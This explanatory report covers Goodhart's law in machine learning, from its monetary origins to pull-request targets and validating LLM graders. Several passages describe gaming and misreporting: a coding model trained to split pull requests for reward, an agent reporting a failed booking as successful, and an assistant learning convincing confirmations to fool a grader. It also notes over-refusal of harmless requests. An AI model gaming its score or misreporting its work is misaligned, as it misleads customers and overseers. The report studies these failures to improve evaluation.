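# Goodhart's law in machine learning: why a good score is necessary but not sufficient for deployment

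## What Goodhart's law says and what machine learning measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people start using it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, and began in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy. Social scientists later applied it to schools and universities. It is relevant to machine learning because developers build these systems by optimising numbers. A system's behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of internal values, called parameters, to fit data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Developers need a number to define what counts as an improvement during this adjustment, and they use other numbers to compare finished systems and choose which to deploy.

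In this report, the *goal* is what the developer or user wants from the system, and usually nobody can measure it directly. A *metric* is a number that stands in for the goal. The report calls a metric a *proxy* when discussing the gap between it and the goal. A metric becomes a *target* when a person or a training procedure optimizes it.

### From monetary targets to an adage

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They looked for a quantity they could steer that had moved with national income in the past, and settled on the money supply, a total of cash and bank deposits that can be defined narrowly or broadly. The Bank of England, which Goodhart joined in 1968, asked him to find out how predictable the public's demand for money was. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable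 equation for both the narrow total, M1, and the broad one, £M3. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure and used the equation as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable equation meant that interest rates alone could keep money growth in check.

The new regime began in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the new regime. Banks were now free to compete and offered much better rates on large deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back. Doing this raised £M3 without financing any spending.

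An oil shock and a property boom occurred in the same years, so a failed forecast would not have been remarkable by itself. But the M1 equation kept working in Britain through the same boom. Money equations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the equation that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred monetary indicator.

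Goodhart stated this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. A regularity found in past data, he said, "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it to control the economy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In the 1997 memoir, he dropped "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse", but the evidence supports the hedged 1975 wording.

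The same account compares the law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when a policymaker changes the rules, so relationships estimated under the old rules stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law covers this and also the behaviour of the authorities who set a target. They want to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation by others to claim success.

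The familiar adage came two decades later, from writers on accountability and auditing. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and treated it as an inevitable by-product of modern accountability. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist at Cambridge, wrote the version most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) describes this version as a more succinct and more general restatement that follows Hoskin. Strathern uses examinations as one example, arguing that the more a good result is expected, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

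Something went missing in the shortening. Goodhart's sentence concerned a relationship between two quantities, and it described a tendency. The adage concerns the quality of a single measure, and it is categorical. Read literally it is false, since students who work towards a well-made examination often do learn the subject. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, start from a more careful idea, *overoptimisation*: a metric that can improve a system comes into such heavy use that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. That wording allows for a stretch in which chasing the metric works, and most machine learning takes place in that stretch. (They also sort the ways it can go wrong into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.)

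Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, reached a similar idea, probably before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. In one case, in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test, much as a model can be trained on its test data. Campbell concluded that achievement tests may well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but stop being so when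 the score becomes the purpose of the teaching.

### A measure that is the target by construction

A central bank could have monitored £M3 without targeting it, but developers cannot train a model without optimizing some metric. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) shows this from the textbook definitions. On Tom Mitchell's standard definition, a program learns from experience *E* at a class of tasks *T* if its performance, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. Learning is therefore undefined without *P*. Somebody has to choose *P*, which includes deciding whether to give partial credit and how to weigh frequent medium-sized mistakes against rare large ones.

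The definition is narrower in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks (models made of many layers of simple adjustable units). Training means finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ), so the target is by definition a measure. The cost typically combines a performance measure, computed over the whole training set, with regularisation terms, which penalise overly complex solutions.

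The law's precondition therefore always holds during training, but this does not establish how much harm follows. Thomas and Uminsky claim only that the risks of optimising a metric become more likely and more serious. The mechanism also differs from the one in Goodhart's story, in which bankers notice a change in the rules and look for a profit. A training procedure searches a vast space of parameter settings for ones with a low loss, and nothing in the procedure steers it away from settings that lower the loss without serving the goal. People's incentives matter again once lenders and other institutions act on a model's output. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (2023) analyses that case with an economic model and finds that statisticians who ignore the costs of manipulation penalise complexity by the wrong amount for society.

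### The chain of stand-ins

Developers use several metrics on the way from a goal to a finished product, and each stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a company may want an assistant that fixes bugs so that the software works again, nothing else breaks, and other programmers can still maintain the code next year. Nobody can compute whether a fix meets all three conditions at the time it is made.

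**Training data and loss.** The company starts by collecting existing code and text. The *loss* is a penalty calculated on those examples. For a language model, it grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Even before training begins, the data can be a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure. Thomas and Uminsky recount a study of medical records in which the best predictors of a future stroke included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a particular billing code, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot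 of health care.

**Reward model or grader.** A model that predicts code well may still repair it badly, so developers next have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For open-ended answers, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For code, it often comes from a *grader*, which may be a program that runs tests on the repair. An algorithm is again the optimiser, but it now raises a score produced by another imperfect program. Such scores can be badly wrong. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states when they wrote, that gave good scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

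The **validation set** is a group of examples that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of the model that differ in their settings, their data or when training stopped. Developers optimise the validation score by keeping the version that scores best, though this involves far fewer choices than gradient descent does.

**Public benchmark.** A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets outsiders compare models from different companies. Many people optimise for it at once. Each company can choose its training data, model version and *harness* (the prompts, tools and retries around the model during the test) to raise its score. Researchers across the field keep the methods that raised scores, and customers who buy by ranking give companies more reason to raise theirs.

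**Release decision.** Finally, someone compares the scores and any other evidence against a threshold. The organisation is now the optimiser. It keeps revising the system until the system meets the threshold, and it may be tempted to change the threshold. Goodhart's remark about authorities who want to claim a success applies more directly here than at any earlier stage.

A discrepancy between metric and goal, ξ in the equation M = G + ξ, can enter at any of these links, and it may not be detected at later ones.

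### Overfitting, the simplest case

The loss shows the whole pattern in miniature. Suppose there are *n* training examples, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*. The training loss is the average penalty over those examples:

L_train(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example *i* and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. What the developer cares about is L(θ), the average penalty on new cases of the same sort. For a parameter setting fixed in advance, L_train is a fair estimate of L, too high on some samples and too low on others but right on average. Training spoils that fairness, because it picks θ for having a low L_train. A setting can score well because it captures something true about the task, or because it happens to suit the accidents of these *n* examples, and the procedure has no means of telling the two apart.

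Early in training most of the gain comes from real patterns, so the training loss falls and accuracy on new data rises. Later the real patterns run out. The training loss keeps falling while accuracy on new data stops improving, and often it then gets worse. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting*. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements, for a training loss of zero, and swing wildly in the gaps between them. A straight line that misses every point by a little may predict the eleventh much better. (The effect does not simply grow with the size of the model. Networks with far more parameters than examples can fit their training data exactly and still predict well.)

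The usual remedy is to watch the score on the validation set and stop training once it no longer improves. This works because held-back examples from the same source closely match what the developer wants at this link, and they are easy to obtain.

The validation set also becomes less reliable if developers use it too often to choose between models. Imagine 1,000 models that all guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will most likely get 17 right, but it will average 10 on 20 fresh questions, so a fresh set quickly shows that the score was luck. The later links have no equally easy check. For example, developers have no held-out data before release that shows whether other programmers can still maintain the model's code a year later.

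### What "necessary" and "not sufficient" mean

*Deployment* is the use of a system under real conditions. The claims that a good score is necessary for deployment and that it is not sufficient need separate support.

"Necessary" means that a system is not ready for deployment if it fails a valid test of an ability it needs. A system with that ability would pass the test, so one that fails lacks something the goal requires.

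"Not sufficient" means that a system can pass the test and still fail to meet the goal in use. This can happen in two ways. The system may pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure, as a Texarkana pupil could by learning the answers to particular items. Or it may have that ability but lack others that the job requires and the test did not measure.

The first half of the claim, that a good score is necessary, holds only if the test is valid. Suppose the repair assistant fails because the grader accepts only one exact wording of an error message, or because the harness gave it no way to run the code. The company has then learned nothing about the assistant's skill at repairs, and withholding the product on that evidence would be a mistake. A low score can justify withholding the product only after somebody has checked that the failures reflect poor repairs.

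If a test is valid, a failure usually deserves more trust than a pass. Nearly all the optimisation pressure in the chain pushes scores up, so the errors it causes are mostly false passes. A score that stays low despite everyone's efforts to raise it is hard to dismiss. Sometimes, though, the pressure pushes scores down. Campbell mentions rumours that staff in compensatory schooling gave the initial test in a way designed to keep scores low, so that the later gains would look larger.

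## An example from software teams: splitting pull requests to raise the count

Software teams provide an everyday example of how a score can double under pressure without any progress toward the goal. A *pull request* (PR) is a proposed change to a shared body of code. One programmer submits it, another reviews it and may ask for corrections, and then somebody merges it into the shared code. Services such as GitHub log each step, so a manager can easily count merged PRs per developer per month. But the manager wants working software that is useful to somebody, which is much harder to measure.

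### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer merges 20 PRs a month, each 200 lines long. Her manager tells her to reach 40. She writes the same code as before and submits each change in two halves. Suppose that a reviewer spends 15 minutes on every PR whatever its size, to work out what it is for and get it running, plus one minute for every 10 lines. With *n* PRs and *L* lines in total, a month's reviewing takes

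15*n* + *L*/10 minutes.

The total *L* stays at 4,000 lines, so reading always takes 400 minutes and only the fixed part grows.

| PRs a month | Lines in each | Lines delivered | Review time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 700 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 1,900 |

Splitting the same work into 40 pull requests doubles the developer's count without delivering any more code, and it raises review time by 43%. Her colleagues spend five more hours on review that month, and nobody reports those hours to the manager.

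Before the target, the PR count was a fair guide to the amount of code because everyone's PRs ran to about 200 lines. The manager still counts PRs the same way, but their size, which held steady while nobody had a reason to change it, now shrinks as the count goes up.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Splitting pull requests is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial effect. The PR count can also illustrate the other three kinds in their classification, two of which require no reaction from the developers.

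Start with luck. Write the count as M = G + ξ, where G is the value of a developer's work, measured in typical PRs, and the discrepancy ξ is chance: an easy batch of bugs, or a long change that happened to merge on the 31st and not on the 1st. A manager who picks out the highest counts picks people who do a lot and also people who had a good month. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and luck averages zero, the expected value of G for somebody who scored *m* is

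E[G | M = *m*] = μ + (σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)) × (*m* − μ)

where μ is the team's average and the two σ² terms are the variances of G and ξ. With an average of 20 and equal variances, a developer who merged 30 PRs has an expected G of 25. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that it looks like the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise an estimate in the light of evidence, and the source of the formula above) gives the size of the discount. The developer with 30 is still the manager's best bet. He should just expect fewer than 30 from her next month.

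That discount relies on data from ordinary months. Suppose that among developers who merge between 10 and 30 PRs a month, each additional PR goes with about the same additional value. A manager who sets a target of 100 is assuming that this relationship holds at counts nobody on the team has ever reached. Developers may run out of changes worth making, so that a relationship that looked linear between 10 and 30 flattens at higher counts. Or reviewers, faced with about five PRs per developer every working day, may approve them without reading, so that a merged PR is no longer one that someone has checked. Manheim and Garrabrant treat both as *extremal* Goodhart, and call the first "model insufficiency" and the second a "change in regime". Extremal effects are hard to foresee because data gathered around 20 PRs a month may contain no sign of them.

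*Causal* Goodhart concerns why the count and value went together. Perhaps both depended on clear requirements. When somebody writes down exactly what a feature must do, developers finish more changes and the changes are more useful. Raising the count alone doesn't make the requirements clearer, so the value stays the same. A manager who improves the requirements raises both, but the count may then become a poorer guide to value, because the remaining differences between people's counts come from other causes once everyone has clear requirements.

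In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone other than the person who set the metric has their own goals, such as a bonus or less pressure. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, the person under the incentive finds a cause of the metric that the metric's author ignored or assumed was constant, and changes it, as developers do with PR size when they split pull requests to raise the count.

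The boundaries between the kinds are loose. If the manager himself ran a script that cut every PR in half, Manheim and Garrabrant would class the effect as causal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" may be too broad to be useful and that it depends on agents, while the other kinds depend on statistics. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, since the script and the developer produce identical PRs.

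### Effort moves to the measured task

A developer can also raise her PR count by neglecting work that produces no PRs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic account of this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a *principal*, such as an employer, pays an *agent* for a job with several parts that compete for the agent's time and attention. The agent divides her effort so that a little more of it would benefit her equally wherever she spent it. A bonus for one part makes effort there more rewarding, so she moves effort to it from the other parts until the benefits are equal again.

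Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer spends 120 hours a month on 20 PRs of her own, six hours each, and another 18 hours helping colleagues with difficult bugs. After her employer introduces a bonus per PR, she stops helping and merges 23. She hasn't cheated, since the three extra PRs are full-sized and useful. But the company gains only if they are worth more than the help they replaced, and it has no figure for the value of that help.

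Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and people respond strongly to incentive pay. The strong response is harmful because people shift effort away from the parts of the job that nobody measures. The argument assumes that people will do some of that work without a bonus. If developers helped each other only when paid extra for it, they wouldn't help under a fixed salary either.

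In *Bad news*, an essay on productivity metrics, the programmer Kent Beck describes a similar loss between departments. A department that helps another looks worse by comparison, so departments stop doing work they would have done together. The loss doesn't appear in any accounts, and engineering just seems slow.

### What happened at real companies

People who worked under PR targets do describe splitting PRs. Meta calls a PR a *diff*, and its managers tracked diffs per developer per month. In *What Meta’s diffs per developer metric revealed about engineering at scale*, Everingham recalls returning to the company and finding the number everywhere, in reviews, planning conversations and updates from leadership. It had dropped during the pandemic, and leaders wanted it back up. Once it was a target, he writes, it became tempting to split work into smaller diffs, favour low-risk changes and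 avoid hard problems that take a long time. He also thinks the number was misleading even without such behaviour. The codebase had grown and expectations around privacy and safety had risen, so a simple diff took more work than it had in 2019, and the count could fall even if people worked just as hard.

*Leaving Uber in 2022 was the best thing I did for myself*, by a former Uber developer, describes a similar case in the second half of 2021, when automated dashboards counted PRs per month. Developers began to make PRs that were frivolous or smaller than necessary. The writer was also tempted to split related changes and says it "felt fake." In *The Dev Metrics Game*, Di Chiappari tells a second-hand story of a team lead who quadrupled the number of deployments in a quarter by breaking every feature into tiny PRs, and won a promotion. These accounts are good evidence that splitting happens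 and that people know when they are doing it, but they include no figures on how common it is.

A count can double after a manager sets a target without anyone gaming it, and the most detailed study of such a case suggests that this is what happened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (PRs) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged PRs per engineer within twelve months with the help of AI coding tools. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 PRs, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month.

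To separate the effect of the tools from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output barely changed at the date of the mandate. It rose by about 12% when a developer took up AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the old level on their main estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. One of the stricter methods also gave a result that was not statistically significant.

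He and colleagues then checked whether developers were splitting their PRs. Splitting would have shrunk the median PR, but it grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than PRs as a whole, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This evidence counts heavily against splitting as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the company got twice the value. AI tools may write wordier code, and the researchers had no data on what the added code accomplished.

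Over the same period, the number of PRs at the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of PRs that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Even so, the share of PRs that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

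The steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, as they point out, because the check that a PR had to pass was changing. The data on reversals are better evidence, and suggest that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. However, reversals would not reveal code that works today but that nobody can maintain in two years. A merged PR in 2026 had usually received less human scrutiny than one in 2024, so the counts for the two years don't measure quite the same thing, even if no developer tried to inflate them.

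Activity can also grow more than results do in studies that aren't about targets. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They estimate that adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raises commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer works on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%. The gap between activity and releases is wider for agents that write code alongside the developer, which they estimate raise lines of code by 741%, PRs by 65% and releases by 20%.

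Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code and prepare the release, and AI-written code is a poor substitute for that effort. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human effort in fixed proportion. A simplified version of their model gives a sense of how tight this is. Let X be the code coming in and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and assume for simplicity that they carry equal weight. Output is then

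Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

They also found more new apps overall in four large software marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study has little direct information on quality and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. It gives no reason to suspect the developers of gaming a metric, but a manager who read the 180% as a measure of finished software would still be badly wrong.

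### When gaming the count helps

The worked example assumed that reviewers read at the same pace however long the PR is, which many engineers would dispute. A reviewer with 200 lines to read has more to keep in mind and may miss a fault that would stand out in 100. In the example, two half-sized PRs take 50 minutes to review in total. If reading all 200 lines in one PR takes more than 35 minutes, instead of the 20 the example assumed, the single PR takes longer to review and splitting it saves the reviewer time. However, some changes only make sense whole, and splitting them makes them harder to review.

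Microsoft uses this idea to measure its own engineers. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026), in *EngThrive*, describe a system that covers tens of thousands of developers and follows a principle they call "gaming alignment", which means choosing metrics that people can only game by doing something useful. Their main example is the time a new employee takes to complete a first PR. One organisation of about 4,000 developers deliberately gamed this metric by giving newcomers trivial first tasks. The time improved by 30%, and over the next twelve months those newcomers produced 23% more PRs than a control group. Interviews suggested that this was because newcomers had to set up their machines, learn the tools and pick up the team's vocabulary even for a trivial PR. The result is encouraging, but the long-term benefit is itself a PR count, and Houck and colleagues do not explain how they formed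 the control group.

In LeadDev's *Is Microsoft’s EngThrive framework immune to Goodhart’s Law?* (2026), Brian Houck agrees that the easiest way to game a count of pull requests is to split work into many small ones. He thinks this is a good thing, because small pull requests are easier to review and test.

The system does not depend on that claim. Houck and colleagues call PR velocity an inadequate measure of speed on its own because it covers one stage of the work. Their main measure of speed is the time from first planning until customers have the result. They accept a gain in speed only if ease of work and quality do not decline, and they check that developers are not suffering for it, since unhappy developers are far more likely to report being unproductive and twice as likely to leave within a year. To show how a single number can mislead, they cite the first two months of compulsory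 remote work in early 2020, when PRs per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. However, one of their quality measures, the number of PRs completed per incident, has the same weakness as the worked example, because a team can double that ratio by halving the size of its PRs, without preventing any incidents.

David Manheim, who co-wrote the fourfold classification, told LeadDev that people can game any single metric and any group of metrics. But he thinks that pushing a metric moderately correlated with the goal often helps, "if you don't do it too much". He worries about pressure, which is light when a number only appears on a dashboard and heavy when it determines somebody's pay. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* adds that combining measures into a weighted score, such as 0.7X + 0.3Y, creates one more metric that is open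 to the same distortion. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview that a metrics company paid for, Beck warns that the damage goes beyond bad data, since people "degrade the system to produce the number".

Houck and Manheim disagree less than they seem to. The first-PR experiment applied only light pressure, to one PR per newcomer, and Microsoft does not use EngThrive's numbers to rank or assess individual engineers, a restraint Manheim praises. A year-round bonus for every PR would apply far more pressure, and we can't predict its effect from the newcomers' result.

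### From a developer to a training procedure

The example carries over to machine learning. Suppose a company trains a coding model and gives it one point for every PR that a reviewer accepts. In some attempts the model happens to split a change into two PRs, which earns two points instead of one. Training favours those attempts, and after enough rounds the model splits nearly everything. As in the developer's case, PR size could vary and the score didn't penalise small ones.

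But the developer knows that she is splitting. Her manager can ask her about it, and her own standards, or the irritation of her reviewers, may stop her at 40. A training procedure needs no such knowledge or intention, because it only has to favour whatever scored higher. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* makes this point with the peacock. On one account, peahens prefer fine plumage because it goes with fitness, and over generations the plumage grows at the expense of fitness, though no bird ever planned it. (Scientists still disagree about what the tail is for.)

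This makes "adversarial" an awkward label for the model's behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word for an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric, and the model in the example need not have a goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a reward model, also uses the word only for a system that actively manipulates its proxy. Such manipulation was not expected in that study's experiments because the models were not powerful enough, but the paper warns that later models might be.

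The reviewer receives the same split PRs whether the model is manipulating its score or training has merely favoured splitting. A developer may stop splitting PRs if a manager explains what the count was for, but a training procedure will keep favouring split PRs until somebody changes the score.

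## Choosing a metric and checking what it measures

Developers need scores despite these problems, because training is impossible without them. They also need scores to choose between versions that differ by a few percentage points and to catch *regressions*, which are abilities that an earlier version had and a later one has lost. If an update makes a support assistant wrong on one in twenty of the billing questions it used to answer correctly, a fixed test with several hundred billing questions will probably reveal the change, but someone who tries the assistant for an afternoon probably won't notice it.

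Unaided judgement is also inconsistent. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students decide whether AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) had completed tasks on a phone. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the runs on average, although the only options were success and failure. A scoring rule applies the same standard to every version, though it doesn't settle which student is right. Thomas and Uminsky criticise metrics but still want to keep them for testing hypotheses and getting beyond hunches.

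### From the goal to a list of shortcuts

A company building a customer-support assistant should first write down that the assistant's goal is to solve the customer's problem within company policy and tell the customer truthfully what it did. The company should also record who is harmed by each kind of failure. If the assistant announces a refund that it never sent, the customer loses money and the company may not hear about it for weeks. If it hands an easy case to an employee, the company loses a few minutes of staff time. Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving the people a system will affect most, and customers may well know of failures that no developer would list.

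Next, the company chooses as its metric the share of transcripts that an automatic grader passes. The grader is a second language model, often called an *LLM judge*, that reads a transcript and decides whether the assistant resolved the request.

Before relying on this number, the company should list the easiest ways to raise it while failing the goal. The assistant could confidently confirm something it hasn't done, give a refund to everyone who complains, or do nothing at all. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested doing nothing on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the booking database stays the same. An agent that returned empty responses passed all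 of these tasks and scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, scored 35%.

Developers can test for many shortcuts by writing a trivial program that takes the shortcut and scoring it. If the program scores well, they should fix the grader or the tasks before training anything.

### Comparing the grader with experts

In this invented example, the company then has experts judge a sample of 200 transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts.

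| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The assistant's success rate is 75% according to the grader and 65% according to the experts. Of the 150 transcripts that the grader passed, 30 (20%) are *false passes*. Of the 130 acceptable transcripts, the grader failed 10 (7.7%), which are *false fails*. These figures have sampling error. With 150 passes, the data are compatible with a false-pass share from about 14% to 27%.

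Dividing the same 30 false passes by the 70 transcripts that the experts rejected gives 43%. Both 20% and 43% are correct, and writers use "false-pass rate" for either. The 20% is the chance that a passed transcript is bad, while the 43% is the chance that a bad transcript passes. The 43% matters more for judging how easily the assistant could fool the grader.

The difference matters in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026), which studies graders that give credit for form over outcome. In one τ-bench run, the booking system returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and a grader with generic instructions passed the run. Quinn and colleagues showed a language model the grader's mistakes and the true outcomes, then had it rewrite the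 instructions. On 52 failed runs, the new instructions cut false passes from nine to six. The paper describes this as roughly half as many, but it is a third fewer, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. With either set of instructions, the grader also marked eight of the ten successful runs as failures. With the new instructions, it therefore passed eight runs in total, six of them wrongly. A company that relied on those passes would be wrong three times in four, even though the grader's false-pass rate by the second definition was only 11.5%.

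Giving the grader more to look at may help more than rewording its instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A grader that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, fault-free runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Counting only the faults it caught, and not the false alarms, would have wrongly suggested that it could detect these faults. When the grader saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it perfectly separated the runs with these faults from the clean ones.

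Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than false fails, since a false pass lets a broken agent ship and a false fail only causes a retry. That is reasonable when a grader screens individual outputs, but less so when its verdicts are used to train a model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or abstain. One grader wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, and the loss did not show in its overall accuracy or abstention rate. The company should therefore break its expert check down by type of request. Ten false fails in 130 may be harmless if they are scattered across types, but not if all ten are requests to cancel an account.

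Wang and colleagues found that graders both fail successful runs and pass failed ones. They tested 30 combinations of grading method and language model on 931 phone runs, and each combination misclassified between 9% and 24% of them. Among the runs that most methods misgraded using GPT-5-mini, the usual mistake was failing a successful run. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 such runs were false passes. Wang and colleagues also trained agents against two graders with the same accuracy, 88.8%. About 6% of one grader's passes were false, compared with about 20% of the other's. The agent trained with the first grader did slightly better at its best point, 42.6% against 39.9%, but the two agents tied at the end of training on the full set of tasks. This is only weak evidence that false passes do more damage in training than false failures.

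### Why the check has to be repeated

Suppose the company trains the assistant against the grader, and the pass rate rises from 75% to 90%. Since it knows the grader's error rates, it might try to correct the new figure. The grader passed 92.3% of acceptable transcripts (120 of 130) and 42.9% of unacceptable ones (30 of 70). If *p* is the true share of acceptable transcripts, the pass rate should be

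0.923*p* + 0.429(1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 0.90 gives *p* ≈ 0.95, an apparent improvement of 30 points on the original 65%.

But perhaps the assistant has only learned to end with a more convincing confirmation, and experts would still accept 65% of its transcripts. The raw score then overstates the improvement by 15 points, and the corrected score overstates it by 30. The correction enlarges the error because it divides any new bias by 0.49, the difference between the grader's two old pass rates. A grader's error rates depend on the outputs it grades, so they can change when training changes those outputs.

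*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports this in real systems. Three LLM judges assessed the work of 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that scores repairs with each project's software tests, which have faults of their own. The judges wrongly accepted failed repairs more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same tasks. Correcting a new version's score with the judges' error rates on the previous version raised the average error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The 19.5-point figure is rough because the correction broke down in about a quarter of the resampled datasets. Li did not train any agent against the judges, so direct optimisation could make the problem worse.

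Some teams instead keep a set of old outputs with expert labels and periodically rerun the grader on them. This can reveal that the grader has changed. Li points out that it can't reveal new kinds of mistakes made by the new system, because the old outputs don't contain them.

The repeated check should concentrate on the transcripts with the highest scores. The grader is most likely to have scored these too generously, just as the highest PR counts were the most likely to include luck. Training also reinforces these transcripts. If the grader scores out of 100 and one transcript in twenty gets more than 95, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten of these. The company could have its experts read 100 top scorers and 100 transcripts chosen at random, and report the two results separately. It needs the random half, including some transcripts that the grader failed, to estimate false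 fails.

### Pairs, minimum levels and a measure in reserve

The list of shortcuts also helps with choosing a second metric, which should get worse when the assistant takes one of them. If the assistant announces refunds it never sent, more customers will contact the company again about the same problem. If it gives refunds to everyone, the share of refunds that break company policy will rise.

Safety testing already pairs metrics in this way. A model can get a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, so researchers introduced tests of *over-refusal*, which penalise a model for being too cautious. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on both kinds of test and found that those with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. A company that published only its model's refusal score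 would be hiding how often the model refuses harmless requests.

However, a pair of metrics covers only the shortcuts someone thought of. The support company could also reduce repeat contacts by making its contact form hard to find.

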